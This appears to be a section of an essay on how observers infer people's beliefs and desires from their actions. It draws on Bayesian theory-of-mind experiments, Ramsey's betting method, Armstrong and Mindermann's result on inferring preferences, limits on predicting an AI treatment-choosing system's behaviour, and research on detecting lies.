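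Sholei Croom and colleagues ran experiments in which observers' judgments could be checked. They filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to find out either how many objects were in it or what shape the objects were. Other people watched the videos and worked out which question each volunteer was trying to answer, even when the boxes had identical contents. Baker's model does not include wanting to find something out as a separate desire, and it treats the trip round the building only as part of getting lunch.

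### Working back from a trace

Observers often see only the traces of an action. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, gives the examples that a chewed-up pencil suggests an anxious owner and an open door suggests that someone left in a hurry. Their model uses the traces to reconstruct what the person probably did, then infers the person's mental states from those actions. It matched people's judgements better than a model that inferred mental states directly from the traces.

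Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, apply the same idea to a single picture of someone on the way to a goal. The observer doesn't know where the agent started or where it is going. To judge a possible goal $g$ from a snapshot $x$, the observer considers every path to $g$ that passes through $x$:

$$P(g\mid x)\propto P(g)\sum_{\text{paths through }x}\frac{P(\text{path}\mid g)}{\text{length of path}}$$

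Here $P(\text{path}\mid g)$ is high for paths that start somewhere plausible and head efficiently for the goal. Dividing by the length reflects the assumption that the picture is equally likely to have been taken at any moment of the journey. Suppose Mara is equally likely to take a ten-minute walk to the café or a forty-minute walk to the library, and a photograph shows her in the town square. Both routes spend one minute crossing the square. A photograph taken at a random moment would catch her there one time in ten on the way to the café, and one time in forty on the way to the library. The odds are therefore four to one that she is going to the café.

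Chandra and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 200 people and found strong correlations. In one puzzle, an agent needs the right keys to open doors and reach a gem. When people see it standing next to a green key, they infer that it is after a blue gem on the far side of the doors. In another, a fire alarm interrupts someone who is stacking letter blocks to spell a word, and people must work out from the unfinished stacks what the word was and which blocks the person had touched.

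People may not need to consider many possible pasts to infer an agent's goal. An earlier method by Lopez-Brau's group needed over 300,000 imagined paths for each goal on a grid of 49 squares, because it started each path at a door and discarded those that missed the agent's position. Chandra and colleagues start from that position and trace paths backwards, as graphics software traces light back from the camera. Ten paths per goal were then enough for inferences close to people's. This makes it more plausible that people do something similar, although a fast algorithm could give the same answers as people and still work differently. The puzzles were mostly about what the agent wanted or had done, so they are better evidence about inferring desires than about inferring beliefs.

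### Which belief to mention

An observer who has worked out Mara's beliefs correctly will still mention very few of them. If someone asks why she went south, "She thinks the north café is closed" is a good answer, but "She thinks the south café has a door" is a silly one, even though it is more likely to be true. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose which beliefs to mention.

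They showed 41 adults animations of a player looking for keys hidden in boxes, in order to unlock doors and reach a treasure chest. The player often started out with a false belief and changed course on finding an empty box. After each animation, the participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to describe the player that way. Ying and colleagues then compared the average rankings with three measures:

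- A statement's accuracy is the probability that it is true, given what the player has done.
- Its informativity is how much it would tell a listener who can see the scene but hasn't drawn any conclusions from the player's actions.
- Its causal relevance is how much the belief mattered to what the player did.

The third measure has three ingredients. Necessity, $N$, is the probability that the player would have acted differently without the belief. Sufficiency, $F$, is the probability that the player would have acted this way with it. Normality, $p$, is how likely the player was to have the belief anyway, judging by what had happened earlier. Ying and colleagues combine them as

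$$[(1-p)\,N]^{\alpha_1}\,[p\,F]^{\alpha_2}$$

where the exponents are weights that they fitted to people's rankings. Say the observer knows that Mara prefers the north café, and set both exponents to 1. For the belief that the north café is closed, $p$ is 0.2 and both $N$ and $F$ are 0.9, so the score is $0.72\times 0.18$, or about 0.13. The belief that the south café has a door may be just as necessary, but everyone was sure to have it. Its $p$ is 1, so $1-p$ is zero and so is its score.

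Causal relevance matched people's rankings best, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.36 for accuracy alone, 0.43 for informativity alone, and 0.68 for the two together. Adding them to causal relevance raised its correlation only to 0.82. People preferred the beliefs that made a difference to the action over others that the player probably also had, which is close to what Davidson would have hoped for.

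The size of the gap may be partly due to the experiment's design. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose statements that were all plausible, so accuracy could do little to distinguish them. They also told participants to think about what it would feel natural to say on seeing the player's actions, which may have directed attention to beliefs that explain those actions. In many scenarios, the causal measure favoured the same statement as the combination of accuracy and informativity, so the experiment doesn't cleanly distinguish between the two.

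In one case where the model failed to match people's judgments, a player walked to the farther of two boxes. People readily said the player thought a red key was in one box or the other. The model scored this statement low, because a rational player who believed it would have checked the nearer box first. People apparently allow for a player making the mistake of starting with the farther one.

A description of someone's beliefs is a poor guide to how sure the speaker is of each one, because speakers usually leave out the beliefs they are surest the person holds. When people say nothing about what Mara believes, they may be assuming that she believes what they do, or they may not have considered her beliefs at all.

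### Explaining actions without beliefs

People can explain a great deal of behaviour without considering beliefs, and infants may start out explaining it that way. In experiments that Csibra and Gergely describe, nine-month-olds watched a small circle repeatedly approach a large circle, each time jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then took the rectangle away. In some trials the small circle jumped as before, and in others it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer when it jumped.

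Infants usually look longer at things they haven't seen before, and here the straight path was new. So the result suggests that they expected the small circle to take the shortest way to its goal, and found it odd when the circle jumped over nothing. Twelve-month-olds responded the same way. In a further study, infants made similar inferences when the moving shape had no cues that might mark it as alive, such as starting to move by itself.

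Csibra and Gergely call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance. It relies on what they call the principle of rational action, by which a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach that goal given the physical constraints of the situation. An adult would probably say that the small circle wanted to reach the large one and thought the rectangle was solid, but the infant needs only the facts that the large circle is over there and that the rectangle is in the way. This is an early form of the teleology that Perner and colleagues defend as a general account of how people understand one another.

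Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that the looking times can't show that the infants attributed no desires to the circle. They argue that the simpler explanation is enough, and that there was no other evidence of children this young understanding mental states. But later findings suggest a less simple picture. When infants of twelve and a half months see someone reach repeatedly for one object and never for another, they take it as a preference only if the person can see the second object or knows that it is there. The observer of Mara needs the same precaution, because her going south is evidence of what she prefers only if she thought she could have gone north.

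Like that teleology, the infants' version needs an addition to explain actions based on false beliefs. Csibra and Gergely propose that children imagine a situation in which the action would have been reasonable, then attribute the imagined facts to the agent as beliefs and the imagined outcomes as desires. The principle of rational action stays the same.

They compare this with the way mathematicians introduced imaginary numbers so that every number would have a square root. People who know about imaginary numbers still do most of their sums without them. Similarly, people who understand beliefs can still explain most actions from the facts, which takes less effort, and consider beliefs only when the facts don't explain what someone did. Considering beliefs also gives an observer new ways to influence people. An observer who thinks only about the facts can stop Mara by blocking the road,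 but one who thinks about her beliefs can tell her that the café is open.

### Neglecting beliefs

The shortcut becomes a mistake when observers keep using it after beliefs start to matter. In *Belief Neglect*, Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman (2025) found that, by default, participants ignored other agents' beliefs whenever they could predict the agents' behaviour without them. Participants became sensitive to beliefs only after training on a task that required inferring them.

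This result and the food-truck experiments, in which people's judgements took good account of the agent's beliefs, can both be right. People are able to work back to a belief and a desire together, but without some reason to do so they tend to work back to a desire alone. The first food-truck experiment gave them a reason, because they had to rate the student's beliefs after every animation and the display showed them at each step which parts of the scene he could see.

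In the example of the two cafés, it is easy to see why an observer might be tempted to ignore Mara's beliefs. Suppose the observer sees her go south on Monday and wants to predict where she will go on Tuesday, with her beliefs and preferences unchanged. The full calculation gives an 83% chance that she will go south again. An observer who ignores her beliefs and assumes she knows the north café is open gets 79%. A difference of four percentage points hardly justifies keeping track of what she thinks.

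Suppose that on Monday Mara thought the north café was closed, and that on Tuesday morning someone tells her it is open. Monday's walk was no evidence about her preference, so the chance that she prefers the south café is still 40%. The chance that she will go there on Tuesday is $0.4\times 0.9+0.6\times 0.1$, or 42%. The observer who neglected her beliefs assumes she already knew the north café was open, and so still puts the chance at 79%.

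Neglecting beliefs is therefore most harmful when someone is about to learn something. A shopkeeper who thinks customers avoid a product because they dislike it won't tell them that it is back in stock. The error can also last a long time, because each further trip to the south café seems like more evidence that Mara prefers it. If she walks north as soon as she hears the news, an observer who neglected her beliefs will be inclined to say that her tastes have changed.

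A preference that seems to change whenever someone gets new information is a good sign of this error. Another is that the observer can say at once what Mara wants but has to stop and think about what options she believed she had. The experiments suggest that people can work out what options an agent believed she had well enough once something prompts them to consider it. Before concluding from Mara's walk that she likes the south café better, the observer should find out whether she knew that she could have gone north.

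## Ruling out rival explanations of the same action

An observer who knows which cafés Mara thought were open still has several possible explanations of her walk. People go to more trouble for something they want more, and also for something they are surer of getting. So the same walk could come from a strong desire and a weak belief, or from a weak desire and a strong belief. This is an example of underdetermination, in which the same behaviour fits several sets of beliefs and desires.

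### Trading belief against desire

Suppose Mara walks past a stall where she is sure to get tea and goes on to a café that sometimes has cake. The tea is worth 4 to her. A wasted trip to the café is worth 0, so the trip's expected value is the value of the cake multiplied by how likely she thinks she is to find some. If she is 90% sure of finding a cake worth 5 to her, the trip is worth $0.9\times 5=4.5$. If she thinks her chances are only even but the cake is worth 9, the trip is worth $0.5\times 9=4.5$, so it beats the tea by the same amount in both cases.

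Her choice does rule out some pairs. If $p$ is the probability she gives to finding cake and $v$ is what the cake is worth to her, the walk shows that $pv$ is greater than 4. She can't value the cake at 3, for example, or value it at 9 but think her chances are only 30%. Watching her pass the stall every day would make an observer surer of this, but it wouldn't separate $p$ from $v$. Changing what the stall sells wouldn't help either. The observer could learn that $pv$ is 4.5 by finding the drink that only just persuades her to stop, but both explanations already imply that.

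### Ramsey's way out

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a solution in *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926). The observer first finds one belief whose strength they can work out without knowing what the agent wants, then uses it to measure the agent's desires, and then uses those desires to measure all the agent's other beliefs. Ramsey's account is sketchy, but *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) reconstructs it step by step.

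The observer begins with a proposition that Mara doesn't care about, such as that a coin will land heads. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral, though they needn't involve ethics. The observer offers her two bets. One gives her cake on heads and tea on tails, and the other swaps the prizes. If she prefers cake to tea but doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely, because otherwise she would choose the bet that puts the cake on the likelier side. The observer has to check that she prefers one of the prizes, since if she liked them equally, she wouldn't mind which bet she got, whatever she thought of the coin.

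The observer can now use the coin to compare differences in value. Call four prizes $w_1$ to $w_4$, and let $u$ be what each is worth to her. Suppose she is indifferent between a toss for $w_1$ or $w_4$ and a toss for $w_2$ or $w_3$. Each prize has a probability of one half, so the halves cancel:

$$\tfrac12u(w_1)+\tfrac12u(w_4)=\tfrac12u(w_2)+\tfrac12u(w_3)\quad\Rightarrow\quad u(w_1)-u(w_2)=u(w_3)-u(w_4)$$

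Equal differences are enough to build a scale like Celsius, on which the observer chooses the zero and the size of a degree. Say the observer assigns 0 to getting nothing and 4 to the tea. If Mara is indifferent between a sandwich for certain and a coin toss for cake or nothing, the sandwich is worth half as much as the cake. If she also prefers the sandwich to the tea, the cake must be worth more than 8, so the observer can rule out 5. The observer can use other prizes to divide the scale more finely.

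Once the observer knows what the prizes are worth, other beliefs follow. Suppose $s$ is something Mara would accept for certain in place of a bet that gives her $w_1$ if a proposition is true and $w_2$ if it is false. The probability she gives the proposition is

$$p=\frac{u(s)-u(w_2)}{u(w_1)-u(w_2)}$$

For the trip to the café, $u(s)$ is 4.5 and $u(w_2)$ is 0. If the cake has turned out to be worth 9, she thinks her chances of finding it are $4.5/9$, or 50%. If it has turned out to be worth 5, she thinks they are $4.5/5$, or 90%.

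### What Ramsey's method presupposes

Ramsey assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected value for them. He knew that this is false in general, but thought it close enough to the truth to be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is. Elliott suggests that he needed it to hold only for calm, deliberate choices, which makes it much more plausible. But then we can learn little about Mara from the method when she is late for work. Ramsey also needed her beliefs to be coherent in a basic way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that his definition presupposes that the probabilities someone gives to a proposition and to its negation add up to one.

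The offers may change what Mara believes. Ramsey imagined persuading the agent that the observer had "the power of the Almighty" and could deliver any prize, and anyone persuaded of this would probably revise many other beliefs too. Richard Bradley has suggested asking people to choose as if the options were real. This avoids the problem, but the observer then depends on their answers to a hypothetical question.

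To see why the proposition has to be neutral, suppose the observer replaces the coin with a football match. Mara supports the home team and enjoys cake more when she has something to celebrate, so she prefers cake to tea by 6 if the team wins but only by 2 if it loses. If $p$ is the probability she gives to a win, she will be indifferent between the swapped bets when $6p=2(1-p)$. That makes $p$ 25%, but the observer would conclude that she gives the team an even chance.

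The same problem arises when the observer measures Mara's other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between a cake if it rains tomorrow and a cake if it stays dry. She may think that rain has a 50% chance and value cake equally in any weather. Or she may think that rain has only a 25% chance, but value everything twice as much in the rain and two-thirds as much in the dry. A cake worth 6 on the observer's scale then adds $0.25\times 12=3$ to the value of a bet on rain and $0.75\times 4=3$ to the value of a bet on dry weather, just as it would if she thought the chances were even. The observer can't use bets on the weather to tell these explanations apart, whatever the prizes. The method works only if the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state in which the agent wins it.

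Ramsey tried to meet this condition by making the prizes almost complete descriptions of how the world might go, so the weather was already part of the prize. But ordinary people can't imagine a whole world in enough detail to choose it. Elliott also argues that there may be no ethically neutral propositions at all, and he proves new versions of Ramsey's result that don't need them in any problematic sense. Ramsey later moved away from claiming to measure a psychological quantity. His 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, instead treats his probabilities as a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

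### Agents who reason badly

If Mara doesn't always choose what is best given her beliefs and desires, the observer must work out how well she reasons as well as what she believes and wants. For example, someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. An observer who only counts choices will conclude that this person prefers to smoke.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* presents a model that jointly infers an agent's preferences, its false beliefs and one kind of irrationality, hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a delayed reward by $1+kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ is a constant. With $k=1$ and the delay in days, \$110 tomorrow is worth only \$55 today, so the agent prefers \$100 now. But \$110 in 31 days is worth about \$3.44 and \$100 in 30 days about \$3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the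 \$100 when day 30 comes.

The same thing can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose Alice values a vegetarian meal at 10 and a donut at 6, and $k$ is 1 with the delay in minutes. She starts six minutes from the vegetarian café, and the donut store is four minutes along the way. At first the meal is worth $10/7$, or about 1.4, and the donut $6/5$, or 1.2, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donut is worth 6 and the meal, now two minutes away, is worth about 3.3, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but knows she would do the same, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut store.

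Several explanations could fit Beth's route if an observer sees nothing else. If she passes a closed noodle shop, she might have wanted noodles and believed the shop was open. Or she might enjoy a long walk. In one experiment, people knew that the agent's beliefs were accurate and had seen it choose the vegetarian café before. They rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's route, and giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's.

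The model can infer that an agent prefers the place it visits less often. In one set of three lunches, the agent went to a donut store twice and took the long route to the vegetarian café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. Without hyperbolic discounting, the model favoured the donut store and could explain the long walk only as a random mistake. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% said the agent preferred the café.

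That shows that people weren't simply counting visits, because then nearly all of them would have chosen the donut store. It doesn't show that most people would choose the café, because the margin of error is 7 points. The researchers used people's judgements as the standard for their model, but nobody could check whether those judgements were right. They named finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

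### Why simplicity isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer can't work out both what an agent wants and how it reasons just by gathering more evidence about its behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, with whatever biases and errors the agent has. They assume the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation and has to work out the planner and the reward function from that.

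Any reward function fits an agent's behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway. For example, we could say that Mara hates cake, tea and coffee alike, as long as we add that her wants have no influence on what she does.

This planner seems contrived, and it is natural to reply that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find that these explanations of Mara's behaviour are among the simplest:

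- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her do what she does regardless.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she always takes the best option available.
- At every moment she wants to avoid doing exactly what she is doing, and she always takes the worst option available.

Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour will reproduce it when run together, so the shortest description of her behaviour can't be much longer than a description of the pair. Each of the three explanations needs only that description and a few more lines of code, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest explanation that fits.

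Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a mirror image of the true explanation. If $R$ is Mara's real reward function and $p$ her real planner, replace $R$ with $-R$, so that she hates whatever she really loves. Then replace $p$ with a planner $-p$ that reverses any reward function before using it. The two reversals cancel, and she behaves exactly as before:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

Reversing both what Mara wants and how she acts on it adds very little code, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Mara loves cake or hates it and pursues it by mistake.

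Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is more complex than the three simple explanations. They think it would have to specify the strength of every bias. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the account would have to include that too. Their results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable language, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

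### Assumptions that restore the separation

The observer therefore has to assume something about the agent's wants or reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One of the simplest is that agents choose what they want more, apart from occasional random slips. This rules out the rival explanation that Mara reliably chooses what she wants less.

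The earlier figure of 86% for the chance that Mara prefers the south café relied on this assumption, because it had her going to her preferred café 90% of the time. If we assume instead that she goes to the café she likes less 90% of the time, the same walk gives

$$\frac{0.4\times 0.1}{0.4\times 0.1+0.6\times 0.9}\approx 0.07$$

Her walk hasn't changed, but the conclusion has almost reversed.

However, assuming that mistakes are random isn't enough if people make the same mistake repeatedly. An observer who assumes this will see Alice stop for a donut day after day and conclude that she wants donuts. The model with hyperbolic discounting does better because its designers built this mistake into it. But it includes only the mistakes they thought of, and would be wrong in the same way about an agent with some other bias.

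People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Some of these assumptions may come from the observer's own experience. Mara's observer knows what it is like to want cake and walk towards it and, under Grandy's principle of humanity, should expect her desires and actions to be connected in the same way. This assumption seems reasonable for another person, but is harder to justify for an agent less like the observer.

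### Two models of the same patients

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants and that it reasons perfectly may be unable to predict its behaviour, because that also depends on the agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The system wants as many patients as possible to recover, and it knows how well each treatment works in the patients it has seen. Doctors want to use it for people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

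The patients fall into five equally common groups that nobody can tell apart. The table shows which treatments help each group at its usual blood pressure, and what two models of the disease predict for patients on the second drug. Each model is named after the treatment it favours for those patients.

| Group | Usual blood pressure | Recovers at usual level with | At level 1, in the treatment-1 model | At level 1, in the treatment-0 model |
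|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 1 only |
| 2 | Level 0 | Treatment 1 only | Neither | Treatment 0 only |
| 3 | Level 0 | Treatment 0 only | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 0 only |
| 4 | Level 1 | Either | Either | Either |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 0 only |

Both models fit everything the system has seen. Among these patients, 60% recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0, so the system prefers treatment 1 whichever model it has learned. On the second drug, the treatment-1 model predicts that 80% will recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. The treatment-0 model predicts that 80% will recover with treatment 0 and 40% with treatment 1. The system's choices so far don't show which treatment it will choose on the second drug.

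The observer can still put limits on how much better or worse the system believes treatment 1 is than treatment 0. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who are already at level 1. Among them, everyone recovers with treatment 1 and half recover with treatment 0, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 20 percentage points over the whole population. Nobody has seen the other 60% at level 1, so they could raise or lower this advantage by up to 60 points. The system could therefore believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 points worse than treatment 0 to 80 points better.

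We can't rule out either treatment, but the limits still allow some predictions. If the system counted a side effect of treatment 0 as worse than losing 40 points of recovery, it would choose treatment 1 whichever model it had learned. The limits would also be narrower if more patients had started out at level 1. If these patients made up more than two-thirds of the population and their recovery rates stayed the same, the system would certainly choose treatment 1, because the treatment's observed advantage among them would outweigh any possible disadvantage among the rest.

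Bellot and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Watching a system in several environments that it understands gives tighter limits on what it will prefer. But if the system knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, its past behaviour sets no limits on what it will prefer. Even unlimited observation of its behaviour would leave some beliefs open, such as whether the system thinks a patient would have done better as a member of another social group.

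Weaker assumptions also widen the limits. If the system's beliefs about the patients it has seen can be slightly wrong, it might think treatment 1 up to 55 points worse than treatment 0, rather than 40. Or the system may care about its own measure of health instead of the one the observer records. If its measure indicates health at least 90% of the time when the recorded one does, it might think treatment 1 up to 64 points worse. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, there are no limits.

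### What observers recover in simulations

These proofs show what could go wrong in principle. Simulations can measure how much an observer recovers in practice, because the researchers assign the agents' beliefs and desires and so know the right answers. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025, revised 2026) had a language model play characters exploring a grid. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems". Other programs then tried to identify both from records of play. They identified the motivation at least 98% of the time, but the best of them identified the belief system only 34% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing.

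Starace and Soule use "belief system" to mean a moral alignment from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". An alignment describes a character's values, not its beliefs about facts, such as whether a door is locked. The study therefore compares goals with moral outlooks, both of which are mostly kinds of desire, so it doesn't show that behaviour reveals desires much better than beliefs. It makes sense that goals were easier to infer. A character who wants wealth keeps picking up treasure, whereas one who helps a stranger might do so out of kindness, to follow a rule or in the hope of a favour.

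The near-perfect figure for motivations also warrants some caution. The records included questions that the characters asked, such as what a sceptre was worth, so the programs had evidence besides the characters' actions. When other language models played the characters, the same programs identified motivations only about 60% of the time, and their accuracy on alignments was close to chance. The alignment labels may also be unreliable. In one example, a "chaotic evil" character reported a warden for abusing prisoners, and the scoring system rated this as highly consistent with the character's alignment.

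*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of Mara and the cafés. Its simulated walkers choose among 24 places, and each walker may falsely believe that up to five of these are closed. The paper's program learned from examples labelled with the right answers. It recovered the walkers' preferences fairly well, but its F1 score for false beliefs was only 33%. F1 is high only if the program finds most of the false beliefs and rarely reports one that isn't there.

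The program was right about 76% of all the walkers' beliefs, which is worse than always answering "open". No walker thinks more than five of the 24 places are closed, so an observer who gave that answer every time would be right at least 79% of the time. That observer would be attributing true beliefs by default, and would never find a false one. The program's main clue to a false belief was a change of habit. If a walker often went to a place and then stopped going, the walker might think it had closed. But a change of taste would look the same, and Doering and colleagues don't claim that the program could have distinguished the two from behaviour alone.

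### Choosing the next observation

The most useful next observation is a case where the remaining explanations predict different actions. In the earlier example of Mara and the café that sometimes has cake, the observer doesn't know whether she is 90% sure of a cake worth 5 to her or 50% sure of a cake worth 9. The table shows what she would do next in each case, assuming she takes the better option.

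| What happens next | 90% sure, cake worth 5 | 50% sure, cake worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| She passes the tea stall again | Café (4.5 against 4) | Café (4.5 against 4) |
| The stall offers a coin toss for cake or nothing, instead of tea, and the café is shut | Tea (4 against 2.5) | Coin toss (4.5 against 4) |
| A friend tells her the café has cake half the time | Tea (4 against 2.5) | Café (4.5 against 4) |
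| A friend tells her the café has no cake today | Tea (4 against 0) | Tea (4 against 0) |
| The café promises to keep her a cake, and the stall offers a sandwich worth 7 | Sandwich (7 against 5) | Café (9 against 7) |

Seeing her pass the stall again doesn't help us tell the two explanations apart. Neither does the news that there is no cake, which may change what she does, but in the same way whichever explanation is true. The coin toss does help, because it fixes the probability, as Ramsey's method does. The friend's news that the café has cake half the time changes her belief if she was 90% sure, but not if she already thought the chances were even. The promise removes the uncertainty, so only her desire is left to find out.

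If both explanations seemed equally likely at first and she takes the better option 90% of the time, then her choosing the café after hearing that it has cake half the time raises the probability that the cake is worth 9 to her from 50% to 90%. If she then also chooses the coin toss, the probability rises to about 99%, provided that a slip on one occasion doesn't make a slip on the other more likely.

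Changing what an agent knows can also help when the agent reasons badly. Suppose the observer tells Beth, before she sets off, that the noodle shop is closed. If she planned to take the long route for noodles, she no longer has a reason to, but if she planned it to avoid the donut store, she will take it anyway. The observer could instead ask Alice to order lunch in the morning. If she just likes donuts best, she will order a donut, but if she keeps giving in to temptation at the door, she will order the vegetarian meal.

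It is better for the observer to make these changes than to wait for them. People who have heard that a café has cake may have asked because they love cake, so if they behave differently from other people, the cause could be either the news or the desire. The observer can avoid this problem by choosing at random which days to tell Mara about the cake. The observer can also change how much she wants it, for example by giving her a large slice before she leaves home, much as experimenters do with animals in outcome-devaluation tests. If she still walks to the café as eagerly as before, she was probably going there for something else.

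None of these tests can rule out a mirror-image Mara who hates cake and pursues it by mistake, since she would respond to every offer and every piece of news exactly as Mara does. The tests separate explanations only if the observer assumes that Mara usually chooses what she wants. But they can show that the observer's list of explanations is too short. Suppose Mara turns down the coin toss for cake, but keeps walking to the café after hearing that it has cake only half the time. Neither explanation predicts both choices, so the observer should ask whether she goes there for the cake at all.

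## Weighing what the agent says against what it does

If an observer can't tell from Mara's walks whether she goes to the café for the cake, they could ask her. She might answer that she thinks the café has cake about half the time. Working that out from her behaviour would take many well-chosen offers. She can also express beliefs that would hardly ever show in where she walks, such as that the café was better under its last owner.

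Saying something is also an action, and people have motives for it. Suppose Mara tells her brother that the north café is closed. She may believe this and want to save him a walk. Or she may know that the café is open and want its last slice of cake for herself. An observer can infer beliefs and desires from her remark, as from any other action, but several combinations will again fit.

Tooming argues that understanding an assertion already involves attributing the belief it expresses. Observers may usually start that way, but Mara's brother could understand her perfectly while knowing that she is lying. To infer her beliefs from what she says, he needs to know what her words mean, whether she is sincere, and whether she knows what she believes. If he is 95% sure on each point, and the three are independent, he can be at least $0.95^3$, or about 86%, sure that she believes what she said.

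### What the words mean

What someone sincerely says depends on what they believe and what they mean by their words. An observer who knows one can infer the other, but an observer listening to an unknown language knows neither. Inferring a belief and a desire from a single action is a similar problem.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson proposed starting from which sentences a speaker holds true, since an observer can often recognise this without understanding the language. If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true mainly when it is raining near him, the sentence probably means that it is raining. This inference works only if Kurt is usually right about the weather, because otherwise the same pattern would support a different translation. But the observer can't yet learn Kurt's beliefs from what he says, because that requires knowing what his words mean. The principle of charity is meant to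 break this circle by having the observer first assume that Kurt is right about the rain in front of him, and then work out what he means. After translating enough of his sentences, the observer can decide that Kurt was mistaken on a few occasions.

This problem sometimes arises on a smaller scale between people who share a language. In another of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may have misjudged its position, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he had a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. You could check by asking him where the smaller mast was. If he describes its position correctly, he has no false belief about the mast, but he may still be wrong about what the word means, as Burge's arthritis patient is.

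Charity can go too far, because an observer can explain away almost any disagreement by reinterpreting someone's words. If Mara calls the café cheap and the observer thinks it is expensive, they may have different standards, or she may not know that prices went up last week. Asking her what a coffee costs there would help the observer tell which.

Davidson accepted that more than one combination of beliefs and meanings might fit everything a speaker says and does. He compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same facts. The comparison is reassuring only if we can convert one interpretation into the other as easily as we convert temperatures.

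### Whether the speaker is sincere

People are only slightly better than chance at telling from someone's manner whether that person is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 reports, in which 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged statements by strangers. The statements typically lasted just under a minute. Half were usually lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and people were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 48% of the lies, partly because they tended to believe what they heard.

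Bond and DePaulo found little sign that some people are much better than others at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual score was about 75%, no higher than the best score would have been if everyone had guessed. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

Part of the trouble may be that people have the wrong idea of what a liar looks like. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. But most everyday lies cause the liar little guilt or anxiety, and an honest person who badly wants to be believed may look very anxious. Bond and DePaulo found that people seemed more deceptive when they had a strong motive to be convincing.

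Another explanation is that liars don't give observers much to notice. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compares the two explanations across many studies and finds more support for this one. If it is right, teaching observers to look for better signs won't help them much.

Bond and DePaulo found that truths seemed more honest than lies by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in social psychology, and they didn't conclude that people are hopeless at detecting lies. Their judges had to rely on a short statement by a stranger. In ordinary life, observers can often check the facts, ask someone else, or compare a statement with what they know about the speaker.

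Timothy Levine, who studies deception, argues that people should and do presume honesty unless they have a reason for suspicion. His main reason is that most of what people say is honest. In a survey of 1,000 American adults that he helped conduct, about 60% reported telling no lies in the past 24 hours, and about 5% told half of the reported lies. These figures rely on people's own reports of how often they lied, but overturning his argument would take a great deal of unreported lying.

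Suppose that 90% of the statements an observer hears are honest. With the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found, an observer who judged each statement by the speaker's manner would be right about 60% of the time, while one who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Even when a speaker's manner suggests a lie, the probability that it is one rises only from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.4755}{0.1\times 0.4755+0.9\times 0.3866}\approx 0.12$$

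Here 0.4755 is the share of lies that people correctly judge to be lies, and 0.3866 is the share of truths that they mistake for lies. The result would differ in a poker game, where an observer has no reason to expect 90% honesty.

Westra and Nagel, in *Mindreading in Conversation*, give another reason for trusting people by default. If you ask a colleague when tomorrow's meeting is and treat her answer only as evidence of what she thinks, or wants you to think, you still don't know when to turn up. It would be odd to ask someone you already distrusted. But if she says 5 a.m., you will probably wonder whether she knows.

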